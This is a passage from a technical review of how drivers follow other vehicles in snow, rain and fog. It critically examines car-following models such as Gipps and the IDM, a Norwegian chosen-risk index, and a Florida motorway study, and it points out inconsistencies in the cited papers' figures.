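The 60-metre limit excludes the drivers who respond most strongly. At 93 km/h, the limit is a gap of 2.3 seconds, but in the Norwegian data described earlier, car-following for cars ended at 3.9 seconds, or about 101 metres at that speed. A driver who follows at 40 metres in clear weather and drops back to 80 in snow would no longer be recorded as following. Drivers spent less time in recorded following events on the snow sets (38 percent) than on the light-rain sets (47 percent), which is consistent with this effect, though lighter traffic could also explain it.

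Hammit and colleagues conclude that calibrated Gipps parameters can capture how drivers adjust to weather. The simulations partly support this when the parameters in each fitted set are kept together. In light rain, the simulated gap grew by 0.11 seconds, close to the recorded 0.13. In snow it grew by 0.89 seconds, about half the recorded increase, and in heavy rain the simulated increase was seven times the recorded one. The simulated lead vehicle was not the one each driver had followed, so an exact match was unlikely.

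Simulated following distances on bad-weather and clear trips differed by 5 to 7 metres (RMSE) in fog and lighter rain, and by 12 to 14 metres in heavy rain and snow. Two clear trips by the same person would also differ somewhat, so the smaller figures may be ordinary variation. An engineer can use the fitted parameter sets to simulate a range of drivers, but should not treat 1.7 seconds as people's reaction time in heavy rain.

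### Controlled experiments on ice

An experiment can make the parameters easier to estimate by having the lead car repeat the same movements on different surfaces. Rakha, Zohdy and colleagues (2010), in *Microscopic Analysis of Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather*, used data from a controlled experiment of this kind to study following on dry and icy roads for the US government. Takashi Nakatsuji of Hokkaido University in Japan supplied the data, which were not collected on American roads.

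In *Impact of Road Surface Conditions on Human Driving Behavior*, Ranjitkar and Nakatsuji (2013) describe experiments of this kind on a Japanese test track. The lead car followed several speed patterns of varying smoothness while precise satellite receivers recorded the vehicles' movements in summer and winter.

Rakha and colleagues fitted the Van Aerde model, which gives the spacing h between the fronts of two vehicles at a steady speed u:

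h = c₁ + c₂/(u_f − u) + c₃·u

Here u_f is the free-flow speed. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ come from u_f, the lane's capacity (the greatest flow it could carry), the speed at capacity, and the density of vehicles at a standstill. Each driver has a separate capacity, the flow that would result if everyone followed the way that driver does.

*Empirical study of impact of icy roadway surface condition* (2011) tested the effect of ice on these four parameters and on reaction time. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, it found significant differences in all five. The contrast with SHRP2 is understandable, because ice is a much larger change than light rain and the experimenters controlled the lead car. But the drivers knew they were in an experiment, and on a test track they had no ordinary traffic behind them pressing them to go faster. The results are good evidence that ice changes how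 people follow, but weaker evidence of how large the change is on a public road.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Most recent work on following in snow starts from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates acceleration instead of the next speed:

dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/V)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(a·b))

The desired gap, s*, is a distance, while T is the time gap the driver wants. Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b is now the deceleration the driver finds comfortable. The other symbols mean the same as in the Gipps model. If the actual distance s is shorter than s*, the squared ratio exceeds 1 and the driver brakes. If Δv is negative because the vehicle ahead is pulling away, the desired gap shrinks, but not below s₀.

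Luo, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *A hybrid car-following behavior prediction framework for snowy weather*, adapted the model to snow by making a and b depend on the friction coefficient:

a = 3.5·[1 − e^(−6.5(µ − 0.1))] and b = 3.0·[1 − e^(−6.5(µ − 0.1))]

On a dry road with µ = 0.75, a and b are almost 3.5 and 3.0 m/s². On snow with µ = 0.18, they fall to 1.42 and 1.22 m/s². The table applies these values to a driver who is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) and closing on the car ahead at 3 m/s. It also uses the paper's values of T = 1.8 s and s₀ = 2 m.

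| Part of the desired gap | Dry road | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill distance, s₀ | 2 m | 2 m |
| Time gap, v·T | 36 m | 36 m |
| Closing speed, v·Δv/(2√(a·b)) | 9 m | 23 m |
| Desired gap, s* | 47 m | 61 m |

If V is 30 metres per second and the car is 50 metres behind, the model gives braking of about 0.3 m/s² on the dry road and 1.0 m/s² on the snow. The driver on snow starts slowing earlier because stopping will take longer.

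Once the speeds match, however, the desired gap is 38 metres on both surfaces, so lower friction changes how the driver approaches another vehicle but not how far behind it the driver settles. To reproduce the longer gaps that SHRP2 drivers left in snow, a modeller must also raise T or s₀.

The model by Luo and colleagues also allows for drivers misjudging their speed. A driver who is travelling at 72 km/h but overestimates this by 10 percent calculates the desired gap for 79 km/h, and so leaves more room. Luo and colleagues assume that the error grows as friction falls, up to 30 percent on ice. They suggest that poor visual references cause it, but they also write that drivers in snow tend to underestimate their speed, which would shrink the gap in their equation.

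### A term for caution

Yang and colleagues point out that b has an awkward effect in the IDM. Lowering it should describe a driver who dislikes hard braking, but it can make the simulated driver brake harder. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle, the closing-speed term gives a deceleration of

(v²/2s)² / b

where v²/2s is the constant deceleration needed to stop just in time. At 54 km/h and 60 metres from the obstacle, the car needs 1.9 m/s². A driver with b = 2.5 starts by braking at about 1.4 m/s² and brakes harder later. A driver with b = 1 brakes at about 3.5 m/s² straight away. That is impossible on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.225, where the tyres can provide only 2.2 m/s².

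Their Conservative IDM keeps b for ordinary braking preferences and adds a separate term for caution to the desired gap:

(R²/2)·ln(1 + (Δv/R)²)

R is an extra parameter fitted to each driver. The term containing R increases the desired gap whenever the two vehicles' speeds differ, so the driver brakes earlier when closing in and catches up more slowly when the vehicle ahead pulls away. Yang and colleagues cap the speed difference in this term at 4 metres per second when the vehicle ahead is pulling away.

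With R = 8, close to the value fitted to three of the vehicles in snow, the term adds 4 metres to the desired gap in the example above, raising it to 65 metres and the braking to about 1.3 m/s². The term can never exceed Δv²/2, which is 4.5 metres in the example, so raising R beyond 8 changes little at that closing speed. R has no clear physical meaning because the term adds a squared speed to a distance. Like the friction formula, the term has no effect when both vehicles travel at the same speed.

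Yang and colleagues tested the model on recordings of real traffic in rain and snow. The rain data came from a public set of drone videos of an expressway in Asia. For snow, they flew a drone over Interstate 695 in Baltimore in January 2024 and recorded 50 minutes of traffic. They used the IDM and the Conservative IDM to reproduce the paths of six vehicles in each kind of weather. Switching from the IDM to the Conservative IDM reduced the average error in following distance from 0.61 to 0.59 metres in rain and from 0.23 to 0.20 metres in snow.

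These gains are small, and an extra parameter should improve the fit even if it described nothing real. Yang and colleagues measured the error on the same data they used to fit the models, and most of the snow recordings lasted only 10 to 15 seconds. They also had no recordings of the same drivers on a dry road, so a positive R may describe how some people always drive rather than extra caution in bad weather.

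The fitted values are as unstable as those of the Gipps model. For one car in rain, the IDM gave a comfortable deceleration of 0.18 m/s² and a desired time gap of 0.95 seconds, whereas the Conservative IDM gave 6.13 m/s² and 1.54 seconds, yet the two models' errors in distance differed by only 9 centimetres. For two other cars in rain, the comfortable deceleration ended up close to the search limits in both models. Yang and colleagues count these calibrations as failures, which they attribute to the data containing too little of the right kind of braking.

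### Making caution depend on difficulty

Kashifi, whose 2025 model builds on Fuller's theory of task difficulty, lets drivers become cautious even when the car ahead keeps a steady speed. The model starts from a version of the IDM that treats free driving and following separately, and then adds a third possible acceleration:

a·[1 − (1/(1 − δ))·(v·T/s)^γ]

The driver uses the lowest of the three accelerations. The ratio v·T/s is the measure of difficulty described earlier, and γ controls how abruptly the driver responds to it. The driver's sensitivity to risk is δ, which ranges from 0 to just below 1. With γ = 1, a driver governed by this term settles at a time gap of T/(1 − δ). If T is 1.2 seconds, the gap is 1.5 seconds for a driver with δ = 0.2 and 6 seconds for one with δ = 0.8.

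In principle, δ could describe the response to snow. If T stayed the same, an increase in the gap from the 1.26 seconds recorded in mild weather to 2.24 seconds in snow would correspond to δ = 0.44. But a larger T would produce the same steady gap, so the two parameters can still substitute for each other. Kashifi fitted the model to simulator and naturalistic recordings, not to driving in snow, so this use is untested.

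### Neural networks that choose the parameters

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions*, had far more data from real snow. Drone footage of traffic on a highway in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, gave them 832 records of one vehicle following another in light, moderate or heavy snow. They kept 15 percent of the records for testing.

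Their method uses two neural networks. The first condenses the vehicles' movements, friction, visibility and snowfall over a minute of driving into a short list of numbers. The second converts those numbers into parameters for a conventional car-following model. Training penalizes errors in acceleration and violations of the model's equation, which is why such systems are called physics-informed neural networks. It also penalizes parameter values that are unusual for snow.

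For the IDM, the article's method had an acceleration error of 0.38 m/s², 27 percent lower than the 0.52 from a genetic algorithm. Its distance error was 4.4 metres, compared with 5.6. The best competing neural method had an acceleration error of 0.41 m/s², so most of the gain came from using machine learning at all. The article's own percentages are unreliable. It reports the improvement over the genetic algorithm as 12.7 percent in the abstract and 19 percent in the results, and it lists a 14.8 percent improvement for another car-following model whose error rises from 0.49 to 0.52 in the same table.

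For the same drivers, the genetic algorithm gave a desired time gap of 1.52 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1.85 m/s², while the neural method gave 2.13 seconds and 1.24 m/s². The neural method's values suggest much more cautious driving, but some of the difference may come from the penalty for unusual values, which pulls the parameters towards what the researchers already expected in snow. A better fit does not by itself show that the parameters are more accurate.

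The Chinese recordings also show why the limit on following distance matters. Sun and colleagues included drivers up to 150 metres behind the vehicle ahead, instead of 60. Average spacing was 38.5 metres on dry road and 52.3 metres on snow, while average speed fell from 83 to 51 km/h. Dividing average spacing by average speed gives about 1.7 seconds on dry road and 3.7 on snow. The distance grew by about a third, but the time more than doubled because drivers also slowed down. The recordings do not match trips by the same drivers, so some of the difference may come from who was on the road.

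The study included only stretches of at least a minute in which the two vehicles' speeds differed by no more than 5 km/h. The lower errors apply to steady following in snow, so the study cannot show how well the method predicts what drivers do when the car ahead brakes suddenly.

### Combining several models

Luo and colleagues also predicted acceleration by combining three models. The first is their IDM with friction-dependent braking. The second adds a neural network that forecasts the speed of the vehicle in front one second later, and the third is a neural network that predicts acceleration directly. A final program learns how much weight to give each prediction in different conditions, an approach called stacking.

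The results cover 8,642 stretches of following, with different drivers in the training and test data. The combined model had an error of 0.228 m/s² in acceleration, about 9 percent lower than the 0.251 for the neural network alone. On snow-covered road the errors were 0.266 and 0.295, respectively. A simpler combination of two models had an overall error of 0.238, so the full combined model improved on it by only about 4 percent.

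The claimed 28 percent reduction in error relative to the physical model is uncertain, because the paper gives that model's RMSE as 0.817 m/s² in the text and 0.385 in the main table. The table also gives the model's average absolute error as 0.642, which is incompatible with an RMSE of 0.385 because an average absolute error is never larger than the RMSE for the same predictions.

The source of the data is a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues say they used Norwegian naturalistic recordings and cite a set of 311,908 observations. But Hjelkrem and Ryeng (2016), in *Driver behaviour data linked with vehicle, weather, road surface, and daylight data*, collected those observations with roadside detectors, which recorded each vehicle only once. The data include real snow but lack the accelerations, friction measurements and driver identities that the new model uses. Luo and colleagues also mention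 five months of road records from Narvik, but when describing their data they do not explain what those records contain. Until they explain this, the reported errors are weak evidence that the model can predict how people follow in snow.

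## Cars and trucks in rain and snow on a Norwegian road

The detectors that recorded the 311,908 Norwegian vehicles are on a two-lane rural road near Åndalsnes, on an important route between Oslo and the west coast. According to Hjelkrem and Ryeng, about 2,000 vehicles a day use the road, a tenth of them heavy, and the speed limit is 80 km/h. In *Chosen risk level during car-following in adverse weather conditions* (2016), reprinted in Hjelkrem's thesis, the two researchers used the data to infer how risky drivers thought the road was. Car and truck drivers were both much more cautious when snow covered the road. Car drivers also seemed to respond to falling rain and snow, while truck drivers did not, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

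A detector in the road weighed each passing vehicle and recorded its speed and the time since the previous vehicle. Every ten minutes, a weather station measured precipitation and a camera photographed the road. The researchers sorted the photographs by hand into dry road, wet road, snow-covered road and "visible tracks", meaning bare strips through the snow. They worked out the light conditions from the times of sunrise and sunset. They could not tell a wet road from one with a thin layer of ice in the photographs, and the data include no friction measurements.

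The analysis covers 67,723 vehicles that passed less than five seconds behind another. Those weighing under 3.5 tonnes count as cars and the rest as trucks. Cars averaged a speed of 80.7 km/h and a time gap of 2.43 seconds, while trucks averaged 80.2 km/h and 2.77 seconds.

### Turning speed and gap into chosen risk

Risk is often defined as the probability of an accident multiplied by its consequences. Hjelkrem and Ryeng assume that the probability rises as the time gap shrinks, and that the consequences grow with the vehicle's momentum. Their Chosen Risk Index is therefore

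CRI = V·W / TG

where V is the following vehicle's speed, W its weight and TG its time gap. They used the time gap rather than time-to-collision so that they could include every following vehicle.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travels at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) on a dry road, 2.4 seconds behind another vehicle. Its index is 22.2 × 1,500 / 2.4, or about 13,900. If the driver slows to 70 km/h on snow and lengthens the gap to 3.0 seconds, the index falls by 30 percent, to about 9,700.

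A lower index means that the driver has chosen less risk. Following Wilde, the researchers take this as a sign that the driver perceives more danger. Unlike the Beijing index, this one does not depend on the highest and lowest values in the sample, but the researchers acknowledge that it depends on the formula they chose. If they had squared the time gap, one of the alternatives they mention, the index in the example would have fallen by 44 percent.

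Including weight causes a bigger problem, because drivers cannot change their vehicle's weight on the road. A loaded truck has a higher index than an empty one even if both drivers behave identically. The index can therefore change when the mix of vehicles on the road changes.

### Snow on the road

The researchers fitted separate linear models for cars and trucks. Each model starts from a baseline for dry road in clear daylight and adds or subtracts an amount for every other condition. The car model also has terms for combinations, such as snow-covered road at night. The table gives the resulting index, apparently in thousands of newtons, for conditions without precipitation.

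| Road surface | Cars, daylight | Cars, night | Trucks, daylight | Trucks, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 21.4 | 20.5 | 152 | 177 |
| Wet | 20.8 | 18.9 | 148 | 172 |
| Visible tracks | 14.8 | 14.9 | 108 | 133 |
| Snow-covered | 7.4 | 10.0 | 71 | 95 |

A wet road hardly changed the index, and its effect on trucks was not significant. In daylight, tracks through snow lowered the index by about 30 percent for both cars and trucks, and complete snow cover lowered it by 65 percent for cars and 53 percent for trucks. The 65 percent figure is uncertain because only 18 vehicles followed another on snow-covered road in clear daylight. At night, 229 vehicles did, and the index for cars was about half its value on a dry road.

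Hjelkrem concludes that both car and truck drivers slowed down and left longer gaps on snow. The evidence for longer gaps is more direct than the evidence for lower speeds. On snow-covered road on clear nights, the average of 1/TG (the inverse of the time gap, so a lower value means longer gaps) was 14 percent lower for cars and 13 percent lower for trucks than on dry road in clear daylight.

For individual conditions, the article reports only the product of speed and weight. On those snowy nights, this product was 42 percent below normal for cars. If speed explained the whole drop, cars would have averaged about 47 km/h. That is hard to believe, because a master's thesis by Kvernland (2013), which Hjelkrem and Ryeng cite, found that speeds on another stretch of road were only 4.6 to 12.2 percent lower on snow than on a dry surface. Perhaps the cars on the road in snow were lighter, or the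 detector weighed them incorrectly. If speed had fallen by 12 percent and weight had not changed, the index would have fallen by about a quarter instead of half.

The article's table of relative index values also contains an error. Each value should be close to the product of relative momentum and relative 1/TG, but the published values match the root mean square of the two (the square root of the average of their squares). For cars on snow-covered road on clear nights, the table gives 73 percent of normal, but the product is about 50 percent. Drivers' responses to snow therefore look smaller in the table than in the fitted models.

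Light had little clear effect. On a dry road, the index for cars was 4 percent lower at night than in daylight. For trucks it was 16 percent higher, but trucks were also about 13 percent heavier at night (16.9 tonnes against 14.9), which explains most of the increase. About 64 percent of the observations are labelled as night, so either much of the data comes from the dark months or some of the labels are wrong.

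### Falling rain and snow

Rain that the weather station recorded as "moderate" was heavier than the word suggests. On the station's scale, precipitation is light up to 1 millimetre in ten minutes, moderate from 1 to 5 millimetres, and heavy above 5. Moderate rain therefore ranges from 6 to 30 millimetres an hour, while the Purdue study of Indiana traffic classed anything above 8 millimetres an hour as very heavy.

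The next table gives the index for cars in daylight, calculated from the model's published terms. The numbers in brackets are counts of all vehicles observed in each combination, including trucks, in all light conditions.

| Precipitation | Dry road | Wet road | Visible tracks | Snow-covered road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 (48,258) | 20.8 (12,835) | 14.8 (1,775) | 7.4 (250) |
| Light rain | 18.6 (137) | 20.5 (617) | 13.2 (254) | 12.4 (244) |
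| Moderate rain | 9.4 (18) | 20.4 (135) | 12.7 (92) | 4.9 (39) |
| Light snow | 17.5 (147) | 19.3 (1,720) | 14.3 (73) | 8.5 (24) |
| Moderate snow | 9.9 (19) | 20.3 (24) | 14.3 (58) | 12.5 (29) |

On a wet road, where most drivers encounter rain, moderate rain lowers the index by only 2 percent. On a dry road, moderate rain and moderate snow seem to halve it, but those estimates come from 18 and 19 vehicles, all at night. A road does not stay dry for long in such weather, and the researchers treat these cases as transitional.

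The index was lowest in moderate rain on snow-covered road, perhaps because drivers knew that rain makes snow especially slippery. But on snow-covered road, the index was higher in light rain and in moderate snow than with no precipitation, as if drivers became bolder when more snow fell. With so few vehicles, the differences may reflect who happened to be driving on a few days. The effects of heavy rain and heavy snow were not significant.

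Hjelkrem and Ryeng give moderate rain on a snow-covered road at night as the extreme case, with an index less than a fifth of the baseline. Their calculation leaves out the model's term for a snow-covered road at night. With that term included, the index is about 35 percent of the baseline.

The researchers suggest that drivers respond more to snow on the road than to falling precipitation because everyone knows snow is slippery, so drivers can plan for it before setting out. Rain and darkness often come on gradually, and drivers may react to them only by feel. The researchers also suggest, more simply, that drivers were adjusting intuitively to the actual danger. The detector data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

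### Why trucks might respond differently

Precipitation had no significant effect on the index for trucks (p = 0.29), but the study included only 7,037 trucks, too few to rule out that their drivers responded to the weather. About 3,700 vehicles passed during precipitation. If a tenth of them were trucks, the estimate for all types and intensities of rain and snow depends on fewer than 400 trucks.

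The baseline estimate is nearly four times as uncertain for trucks as for cars, relative to the size of the index. Light rain on a dry road lowered the index for cars by 13 percent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the estimated effect of light rain is also nearly four times as uncertain for trucks, its standard error would be about 19 points, and the researchers would probably have missed a 13 percent drop. They also did not test whether the effect differed between trucks and cars.

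If the difference is real, it may be because truck drivers already leave more room. In another study in the thesis, Hjelkrem analysed about 670,000 vehicles on the E6, a main road with a 70 km/h limit at the detector. The most common time gap was about half a second longer for trucks than for cars. Gaps grew with the follower's weight up to about 20 tonnes and then levelled off. Using data from other roads, Hjelkrem estimated that truck drivers in rural areas prefer a gap of 2.0 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for car drivers generally. Heavier vehicles brake less strongly, so their drivers need a longer gap in any weather, and that gap may already be long enough for rain. Hjelkrem later built this relationship with weight into the Gipps model.

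Truck drivers also sit higher and can often see past the car ahead, so they may see braking further down the road sooner. They should mostly lose this advantage behind another truck. But on the E6, the type of vehicle ahead made little difference to the gap, which suggests that the view over it matters less than the follower's own braking. Some of the studies that Hjelkrem reviews found shorter gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and others found longer ones.

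The Åndalsnes data include the weight of the vehicle ahead, so researchers could compare trucks following cars with trucks following other trucks in rain. The article does not report this comparison, which might be inconclusive because the data include fewer than 400 trucks in precipitation.

Experience is another possible explanation. Hjelkrem and Ryeng expected truck drivers to be more experienced than car drivers, but a detector cannot record experience or identify drivers from abroad, who may respond differently. *Competence, equipment and behavioural adaptation on Norwegian winter roads* (2021) discusses a suggestion that foreign truck drivers do better than expected on Norwegian winter roads because they feel less safe than Norwegian drivers. Interviews would be a better way than detectors to study such motives. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, used interviews in a project on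 truck drivers' choice of speed.

Speed limiters are a less likely explanation here. They could keep trucks slower in good weather, so that drivers need to slow down less in bad weather, but trucks on this road were on average only 0.5 km/h slower than cars.

### Did drivers take less risk on snow?

Drivers of both cars and trucks chose much less risk on snow than on a dry road, as measured by Hjelkrem and Ryeng's risk index. But the index has no term for friction, so a given speed and gap get the same score on both surfaces. The researchers stress that the index indicates perceived risk and does not measure actual risk.

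The formula makes it easy to see what happens if friction is included. The index has the unit of a force, and equals the steady braking force that would stop the vehicle in a time equal to its time gap. The tyres can provide a force of at most µWg. Dividing the index by that limit gives the share of the available grip that such a stop would use:

V / (µ·g·TG)

The vehicle's weight cancels out of the calculation. In the earlier example, with the middle of Hjelkrem's friction ranges (0.90 for a dry road and 0.225 for snow), the share of available grip needed for the stop is 1.05 on the dry road and 2.9 on snow. The share almost tripled even though the driver's index fell by 30 percent.

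For cars at night, the fitted index on snow was 48 percent of its dry-road value. If weights did not change, that reduction offsets the lost grip only if friction on snow is at least 48 percent of friction on a dry road. In Hjelkrem's ranges, it is at most 38 percent, based on the highest friction for snow (0.30) and the lowest for a dry road (0.80). The reductions for trucks were also too small, with the index on snow at 47 percent of the dry value by day and 54 percent at night. Only the daylight estimate for cars, 35 percent, could be low enough, and it depends on those 18 vehicles.

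At the middle of the friction ranges, cars at night would need about twice the share of the available grip on snow as on a dry road. If lighter cars caused some of the fall in the index, the true increase would be larger. With a 12 percent cut in speed and the recorded change in gaps, the share would roughly triple.

This comparison assumes that the driver may have to stop within a fixed time, whatever the vehicle ahead does. If both vehicles brake equally hard, only reaction time matters, so a longer time gap on snow makes a collision less likely. Drivers on snow were therefore probably safer than on a dry road if the vehicle ahead braked normally, but not if it hit something or if they had to stop for an obstacle themselves. Kvernland measured friction as well as speed, and calculated that none of the observed reductions in speed fully compensated for the lost grip.

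### Other studies of northern roads

Luo and colleagues write that Norwegian naturalistic driving data show significant interactions between precipitation, road surface and light, citing a paper on recognising risky lane changes in snow and ice. They combine the observations from Åndalsnes with five months of road records from Narvik but report no separate results for Narvik, so their study does not independently confirm the results of Hjelkrem and Ryeng.

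The two samples also differ greatly in their share of snowy conditions, perhaps partly because of the Narvik records. Luo and colleagues classify 72 percent of their data as light snow or icy road. In Hjelkrem and Ryeng's analysis, only about 4 percent of the vehicles following another vehicle were on roads fully or partly covered in snow. Luo and colleagues report how accurately their model predicts acceleration, but not how much drivers changed their speed or gap in each condition, so their results cannot be compared directly with the index.

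In *Analyzing extreme muti-vehicle rear-end collision risks in adverse weather*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied groups of three vehicles following one another in Norway. They modelled each group's collision risk and looked for what distinguished the most dangerous groups. In rain and snow, the road surface and the gaps between vehicles mattered more than in clear weather, and speed and weight mattered less. This agrees with Hjelkrem and Ryeng on the importance of the surface, although the study concerns modelled danger and their index is meant to reflect what drivers perceive.

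A different measure can change which condition seems most important. *Rear-End Collision Risk Assessment in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tried several risk indicators on data from rural highways and chose one called following risk. Light had the largest effect on it, ahead of weather and road surface. In the Norwegian models, light mattered far less than snow on the road.

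Hjelkrem and Ryeng's observations all come from one quiet road, where drivers may be used to snow. Other Nordic studies cover more places. Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh (2016), in *Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed*, used almost 60 million vehicle passes at 25 locations in Sweden. Ragnøy and Fridstrøm (1999), in *Wintertime speed limits*, collected 16,786 hourly observations on several rural Norwegian roads while testing lower winter limits. Both studies used hourly speed data, which are good for comparing roads but cannot show how closely one driver followed another.

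The Åndalsnes data include those individual gaps, but only for the instant when each vehicle passed. A driver with a short gap may have been about to overtake, and one with a long gap may have been catching up. Some cars may have had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance the driver chose earlier, perhaps in better weather. The five-second limit also removed any driver who dropped more than five seconds back because of the snow. Hjelkrem estimated that trucks are still following the vehicle ahead at gaps of up to 5.8 seconds, so the limit excluded some trucks that were still following and may have hidden part of their response to the weather.

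## Traffic in fog and rain on a Florida motorway

The Norwegian detectors recorded few vehicles in heavy rain, and the analysis had no category for fog. For *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2018) recorded many hours of traffic in both conditions on Interstate 4 in Polk County, Florida, where bad weather had contributed to many crashes. Average speed was about 5 km/h lower in fog and 12 km/h lower in rain. The average time between vehicles, or headway, was longer, so the researchers concluded that drivers were keeping their distance. The speed result broadly agrees with other studies, but average headway depends on how many people are driving, so it cannot support their conclusion.

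### How the study told fog from rain

A roadside radar recorded the time, speed, length and lane of each passing vehicle, while weather stations beside the road measured visibility, rainfall and wind. The researchers sorted the data into one-minute samples of three kinds:

- clear, with visibility of at least 2,000 metres and no increase in the rain gauge's running total (13,465 minutes);
- fog, with visibility below 2,000 metres and no increase in the total (1,873 minutes);
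- rain, with an increase in the total (3,697 minutes).

The gauge readings in the published sample go down to a hundredth of an inch. Drizzle falling at 1 millimetre an hour takes about 15 minutes to reach that depth, so the "fog" group may include some minutes with drizzle or with spray after a shower.

The limit of 2,000 metres is also generous, since meteorologists normally call it fog only when visibility is below 1,000 metres. FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* summarises a study of an Idaho interstate by Kyte and colleagues (2001), in which speeds hardly changed until visibility fell below 1,000 metres. Below 280 metres, average speed fell by about 0.8 km/h for every 10 metres of visibility lost, so traffic was about 14 km/h slower at 100 metres than at 280. The Florida average for fog therefore probably combines a small response to haze with a larger one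 to thick fog.

The fog samples add up to about 31 hours. Peng and colleagues describe one foggy morning that lasted two and a half hours, so about a dozen like it would account for all the fog data. Minutes from the same morning resemble one another, so the study's significance tests make its results look more certain than they are.

### Speeds and headways compared with clear weather

The table gives the change from clear weather. "Spread" is the standard deviation within a minute, and an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

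| Vehicles | Weather | Average speed | Average time headway | Spread of speeds | Spread of headways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fog | −4.9 km/h | +0.24 s | +0.7 km/h* | +3.8 s |
| All | Rain | −12.4 km/h | +1.53 s | +0.9 km/h* | +3.9 s |
| Cars | Fog | −5.0 km/h | +0.28 s | +0.9 km/h | +4.0 s |
| Cars | Rain | −12.5 km/h | +1.60 s | +1.1 km/h | +4.2 s |
| Trucks | Fog | −3.2 km/h | +0.16 s | +0.3 km/h* | +3.4 s |
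| Trucks | Rain | −9.3 km/h | +1.33 s | +0.5 km/h* | +3.5 s |

Peng and colleagues report only these differences, without the clear-weather averages. In one rainy half-hour, the average speed dropped below 97 km/h when visibility was about 200 metres, then returned to about 113 km/h after the rain. If 113 km/h is typical of clear weather, drivers slowed by about 4 percent in fog and 11 percent in rain. The volunteers in SHRP2 slowed by 3 percent in fog and 6 percent in rain.

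The researchers conclude that weather affects cars more than trucks, which they defined as vehicles over 30 feet (9 metres) long. They did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and trucks may already have been slower in clear weather. If cars averaged 115 km/h in clear weather and trucks 105, rain slowed cars by 11 percent and trucks by 9 percent. Still, truck drivers clearly slowed down in rain. The Norwegian study found no significant effect of precipitation on trucks, but it included far fewer trucks.

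Speeds fell by nearly the same amount in every lane. In rain, they fell by 12.0 km/h in the outer lane, 12.3 in the middle lane and 12.6 in the inner lane, next to the central reservation. The increase in headway varied more between lanes, at 1.37, 1.49 and 1.71 seconds respectively.

### Why average headway is not a measure of caution

Across all traffic in a lane, average time headway in seconds is the inverse of flow, however the drivers space themselves:

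average time headway = 3,600 / vehicles per hour

The paper doesn't give traffic flows, but the formula shows how far traffic would have to fall to produce the reported increases. The table lists this fall for three possible clear-weather flows in one lane.

| Flow in clear weather | Average headway | Flow if headway rises 0.24 s (fog) | Flow if headway rises 1.53 s (rain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 per hour | 6.0 s | 577 (−4%) | 478 (−20%) |
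| 1,000 per hour | 3.6 s | 938 (−6%) | 702 (−30%) |
| 1,500 per hour | 2.4 s | 1,364 (−9%) | 916 (−39%) |

Average headway can rise even while drivers follow more closely. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 vehicles in the middle row are following another at a headway of 1.5 seconds. They take up 600 seconds of the hour, and the other 600 vehicles share the remaining 3,000 seconds, or 5 seconds each. In rain, only 700 vehicles pass in the hour, and 280 of them are following at 1.3 seconds. These followers take up 364 seconds, which leaves 7.7 seconds for each of the other vehicles. The average for the lane rises from 3.6 to 5.1 seconds, about the same increase as on Interstate 4.

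Slowing down does not lengthen the average headway either. If 1,000 drivers still pass each hour after slowing from 113 to 101 km/h, the average headway stays at 3.6 seconds, and the average distance between front bumpers shrinks from 113 to 101 metres.

People staying at home probably only partly explain the increase during rain. According to FHWA, motorway traffic falls by 5 to 10 percent in light rain or snow and by 14 percent in heavy rain, less than any of the falls in the table's last column. Rain may have fallen at quieter hours, or queues further back may have held up traffic before it reached the radar.

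Averaging headways minute by minute can also raise the figure when vehicles arrive unevenly. If 20 vehicles pass in each of two minutes, the average headway is 3 seconds in both. If 10 pass in the first minute and 30 in the second, the averages are 6 and 2 seconds, and their mean is 4 seconds, although the total is still 40 vehicles in two minutes.

The difference between lanes may have a similar cause. A 20 percent fall in traffic lengthens the average headway by 0.75 seconds in a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, but by 1.5 seconds in one that carries 600. The increase could be larger in the inner lane simply because that lane already carried less traffic.

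In fog, the standard deviation of headways rose by 3.8 seconds, while the average rose by only 0.24 seconds. Ten headways of 3 seconds have an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0. Eight headways of 1.5 seconds and two of 9 seconds have the same average, but a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The fog figures therefore suggest that vehicles travelled in bunches with long gaps between them, much as White and Jeffery observed on the M4. But fog often forms in the early morning, when light traffic can be uneven in any weather, so the fog may not have caused the bunching.

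The radar timed each vehicle, so the researchers could have compared gaps only for vehicles close behind another. That would have tested whether drivers left more room.

### The matched regression

Peng and colleagues did allow for the time of day in a second analysis. They matched minutes of bad weather to clear minutes on the same day of the week at the same time, with about three times as many clear minutes in all. They then fitted a conditional logistic regression:

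ln( P / (1 − P) ) = α_j + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

The model works backwards, using the traffic to estimate the probability of bad weather. P is the probability that a minute in matched group j had bad weather, and the four x's are the averages and spreads of speed and headway. α_j stands for whatever the minutes in a group have in common, such as the usual Tuesday rush hour, and it cancels out when the model compares minutes within the group.

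The coefficient was −0.458 for average speed and 0.406 for average headway, so minutes with slower traffic and longer headways were more likely to have bad weather. The sizes of these coefficients are unreliable because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Raising e to the power of each coefficient should give odds ratios of 0.63 and 1.50, but the paper gives 0.787 and 1.236. Dividing the speed coefficient by its standard error and squaring the result should give a test statistic of about 1,457, but the paper gives 14.658. The researchers also coded fog as 1 and rain as 2, although the equation allows only two outcomes, so its single set of coefficients cannot separate fog from rain.

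Matching removes the regular daily and weekly pattern of traffic, but not the effect of people cancelling trips because of rain, so the longer headways in this analysis are still not evidence of caution.

### How engineers derive free-flow speed and capacity

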